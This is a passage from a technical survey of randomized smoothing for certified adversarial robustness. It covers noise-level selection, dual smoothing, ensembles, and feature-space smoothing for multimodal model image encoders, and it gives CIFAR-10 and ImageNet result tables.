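The weight w compensates for some noise levels being the best choice more often than others. The weight v is larger for inputs on which the classifier itself has a large radius, since only those need an equally robust choice of σ. The consistency term is from Jeong and Shin.

The soft labels reflect how much certified radius a wrong choice of σ would lose. The label for each candidate σ is proportional to the exponential of the classifier's certified radius at that noise level. If the radii at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 are 0, 1.6 and 0, the labels are 0.14, 0.71 and 0.14. If the radii are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the labels are closer together, at 0.32, 0.36 and 0.32, because a wrong choice would reduce the radius by only 0.1.

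Sun and colleagues compared the losses on CIFAR-10 with the classifier, denoiser and data held constant, and they report the results as curves. Soft labels gave higher certified accuracy than ordinary labels at almost every radius. Adding the consistency term made the network pick the best σ less often, but far fewer inputs had their final radius limited by the second network. Certified accuracy fell slightly at small radii and rose at large ones, which is the same trade-off as in ordinary classification.

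The system as a whole gives up accuracy for its flexibility. On CIFAR-10, the results were:

| System | Clean accuracy | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.25 | r = 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 7.3% |
| Dual smoothing | 68.3% | 41.3% | 29.0% | 12.7% | 4.7% |
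| Dual smoothing, classifier fine-tuned | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 8.8% |

The fixed level σ = 0.5, without any fine-tuning, beats both dual systems at every radius in the table up to 1.25. Dual smoothing is useful when one system must certify some inputs at radii that σ = 0.5 cannot reach and also have better clean accuracy than σ = 1.0 allows. Choosing a noise level is easier when there are fewer options. With only 0.25 and 0.5 available and no fine-tuning, clean accuracy was 78.4% and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 48.4%, but no input was certified at radius 1.75.

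The fine-tuning in the last row uses plain cross-entropy on denoised images, so it is a useful comparison for FT-CADIS. On ImageNet, a single pass over 2% of the training images raised dual smoothing's certified accuracy from 40.4% to 48.0% at radius 1.0 and from 28.0% to 33.6% at radius 1.5. FT-CADIS gained 5.8 and 7.7 points over Carlini and colleagues at those radii. Fine-tuning with cross-entropy alone might therefore produce much of the FT-CADIS gain on ImageNet, although the classifiers differ. At radius 2.0, cross-entropy added only 1.4 points to dual smoothing, compared with 9.9 for FT-CADIS, so the evidence that the FT-CADIS loss helps is stronger at that radius.

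*Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) describes a related system that sends some inputs to an ordinary classifier, which gives no certificate. On ImageNet, this raised clean accuracy from 57.2% to 80.0% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 42.2% to 28.2%. Both results used the same smoothed network, trained with the consistency loss, so the change came entirely from the routing.

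### Ensembles

An ensemble can make predictions steadier under noise without a penalty for disagreement. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) averages the class scores of k networks that differ only in their random seeds and uses the result as the base classifier.

Noise moves each network's margin up and down. Let ζ be the correlation of these movements between two networks. Averaging multiplies the variance of the margin by

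(1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k

which approaches ζ as k grows. With ζ = 0.5 and ten networks, the variance falls to 55% of its original value and the standard deviation to 74%.

With two classes and a normally distributed margin, the certified radius is inversely proportional to this standard deviation, so it grows by a factor of 1/0.74, or 1.35. A noisy accuracy of 0.84 would rise to 0.91. Drawing more noise samples from a single network does not raise its noisy accuracy, but only estimates it more precisely. As with the consistency penalty, lower variance also makes a prediction more stable when the average margin favours the wrong class.

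Horváth and colleagues found that ensembles of 3 to 10 networks had an average certified radius 5% to 21% larger than that of their strongest member. The highest averages were 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 1.11 on ImageNet. Each ensemble was compared with one of its own networks, so the gain comes from averaging and not from a better loss. Ensembling can be combined with a better loss, but a consistency penalty reduces variance, as ensembling does, so their gains may overlap.

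Running ten networks multiplies the computation for each noise sample by ten. Horváth and colleagues reduce this by running a few members first and the rest only if those disagree. If the required radius is known in advance, they also draw samples in stages and stop early on clear cases, which cut the number of samples by a factor of up to 55.

The ensemble in *CEAR* has five networks, each with its own training noise. The noise level varies by up to half of σ in either direction, so at σ = 0.5 it lies between 0.25 and 0.75. The loss is cross-entropy on noisy inputs, but the labels are the softened class probabilities of a teacher network trained on clean images. The experiments include the same ensemble with equal training noise, which isolates the effect of varying it. On CIFAR-10, with votes weighted by each network's certified accuracy, the results were:

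| σ and training noise | Clean accuracy | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, equal | 79% | 47% | 31% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25, varied | 76% | 49% | 36% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0, equal | 47% | 26% | 20% | 15% | 8% |
| 1.0, varied | 47% | 30% | 25% | 20% | 15% |

Varying the noise adds 5 points of certified accuracy at radius 0.75 for both noise levels, but the gain depends on the voting method. With the geometric median of the networks' class probabilities at σ = 0.5, varied noise lowers clean accuracy from 70% to 63% and certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 25% to 17%.

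The published table's certified accuracy of 5% for the varied ensemble at σ = 0.5 and radius 2.0 is probably an error. Every other method has zero there, and certifying a radius of 2.0, which is 4σ, would need more than 200,000 noise samples per image at the usual confidence level.

No experiment in *CEAR* replaces the soft labels with ordinary ones. The closest comparison is with an earlier weighted ensemble, which differs in both labels and voting rule. With equal training noise and weighted votes, the *CEAR* ensemble was 1 to 4 points better at σ = 0.25, so the soft labels probably contribute little at that noise level.

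### Smoothing the features

Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, often have no fixed list of classes to vote on. In *Provable Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models via Feature Space Smoothing*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) therefore certify the output of the image encoder, which turns an image into a feature vector. They average these vectors over Gaussian noise and bound how far an attack can turn the average away from the clean features.

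Let c be the average cosine similarity between the features of the clean image and those of its noisy copies, and let S = (1 + c)/2. For any change to the image of length at most ε, the cosine similarity between the smoothed and clean features is at least

2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1

The proof uses the same lemma as the smoothing margin certificate, with S in place of a class probability. If c is 0.9 and σ is 0.5, the similarity stays at or above 0.5 for changes of length up to 0.49.

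To increase c, Xia and colleagues train a denoiser before the encoder and a small correction network after it, while the encoder stays fixed. The denoiser's loss is

loss = (1 − c) + λ · reconstruction error

The first term acts like a consistency penalty, with the clean features as the target. The correction network's loss has the same robustness term, plus two terms that keep the features close to their usual distribution. Neither loss contains cross-entropy.

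A certificate for a class prediction also needs a margin. Suppose a classifier compares an image's features with one reference vector for each of two classes. The features' cosine similarity to the correct class's vector is 0.8 higher than to the other vector, and the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.2. With c = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the certified radius is about 0.22, but it would be zero if the difference were only 0.3.

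Xia and colleagues tested the two added networks on 50 ImageNet classes, using the encoder CLIP at σ = 0.5:

| Added networks | Average certified radius | Certified accuracy at r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 6.6% |
| Correction network | 0.62 | 29.8% |
| Denoiser | 0.73 | 46.7% |
| Both | 0.82 | 50.0% |

These gains measure the combined effect of the added networks and the losses used to train them. Xia and colleagues did not train a denoiser on reconstruction error alone, so the contribution of the robustness term is unknown. Ordinary smoothing with the same denoiser and correction network had an average radius of 0.83, so certifying through the features did not increase the radius on this task.

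The effect of the margin is clearer on a task that matches photographs to captions, where many captions are nearly as close to the image as the correct one. With the same encoder, added networks and noise level, the average certified radius on this task was 0.035.
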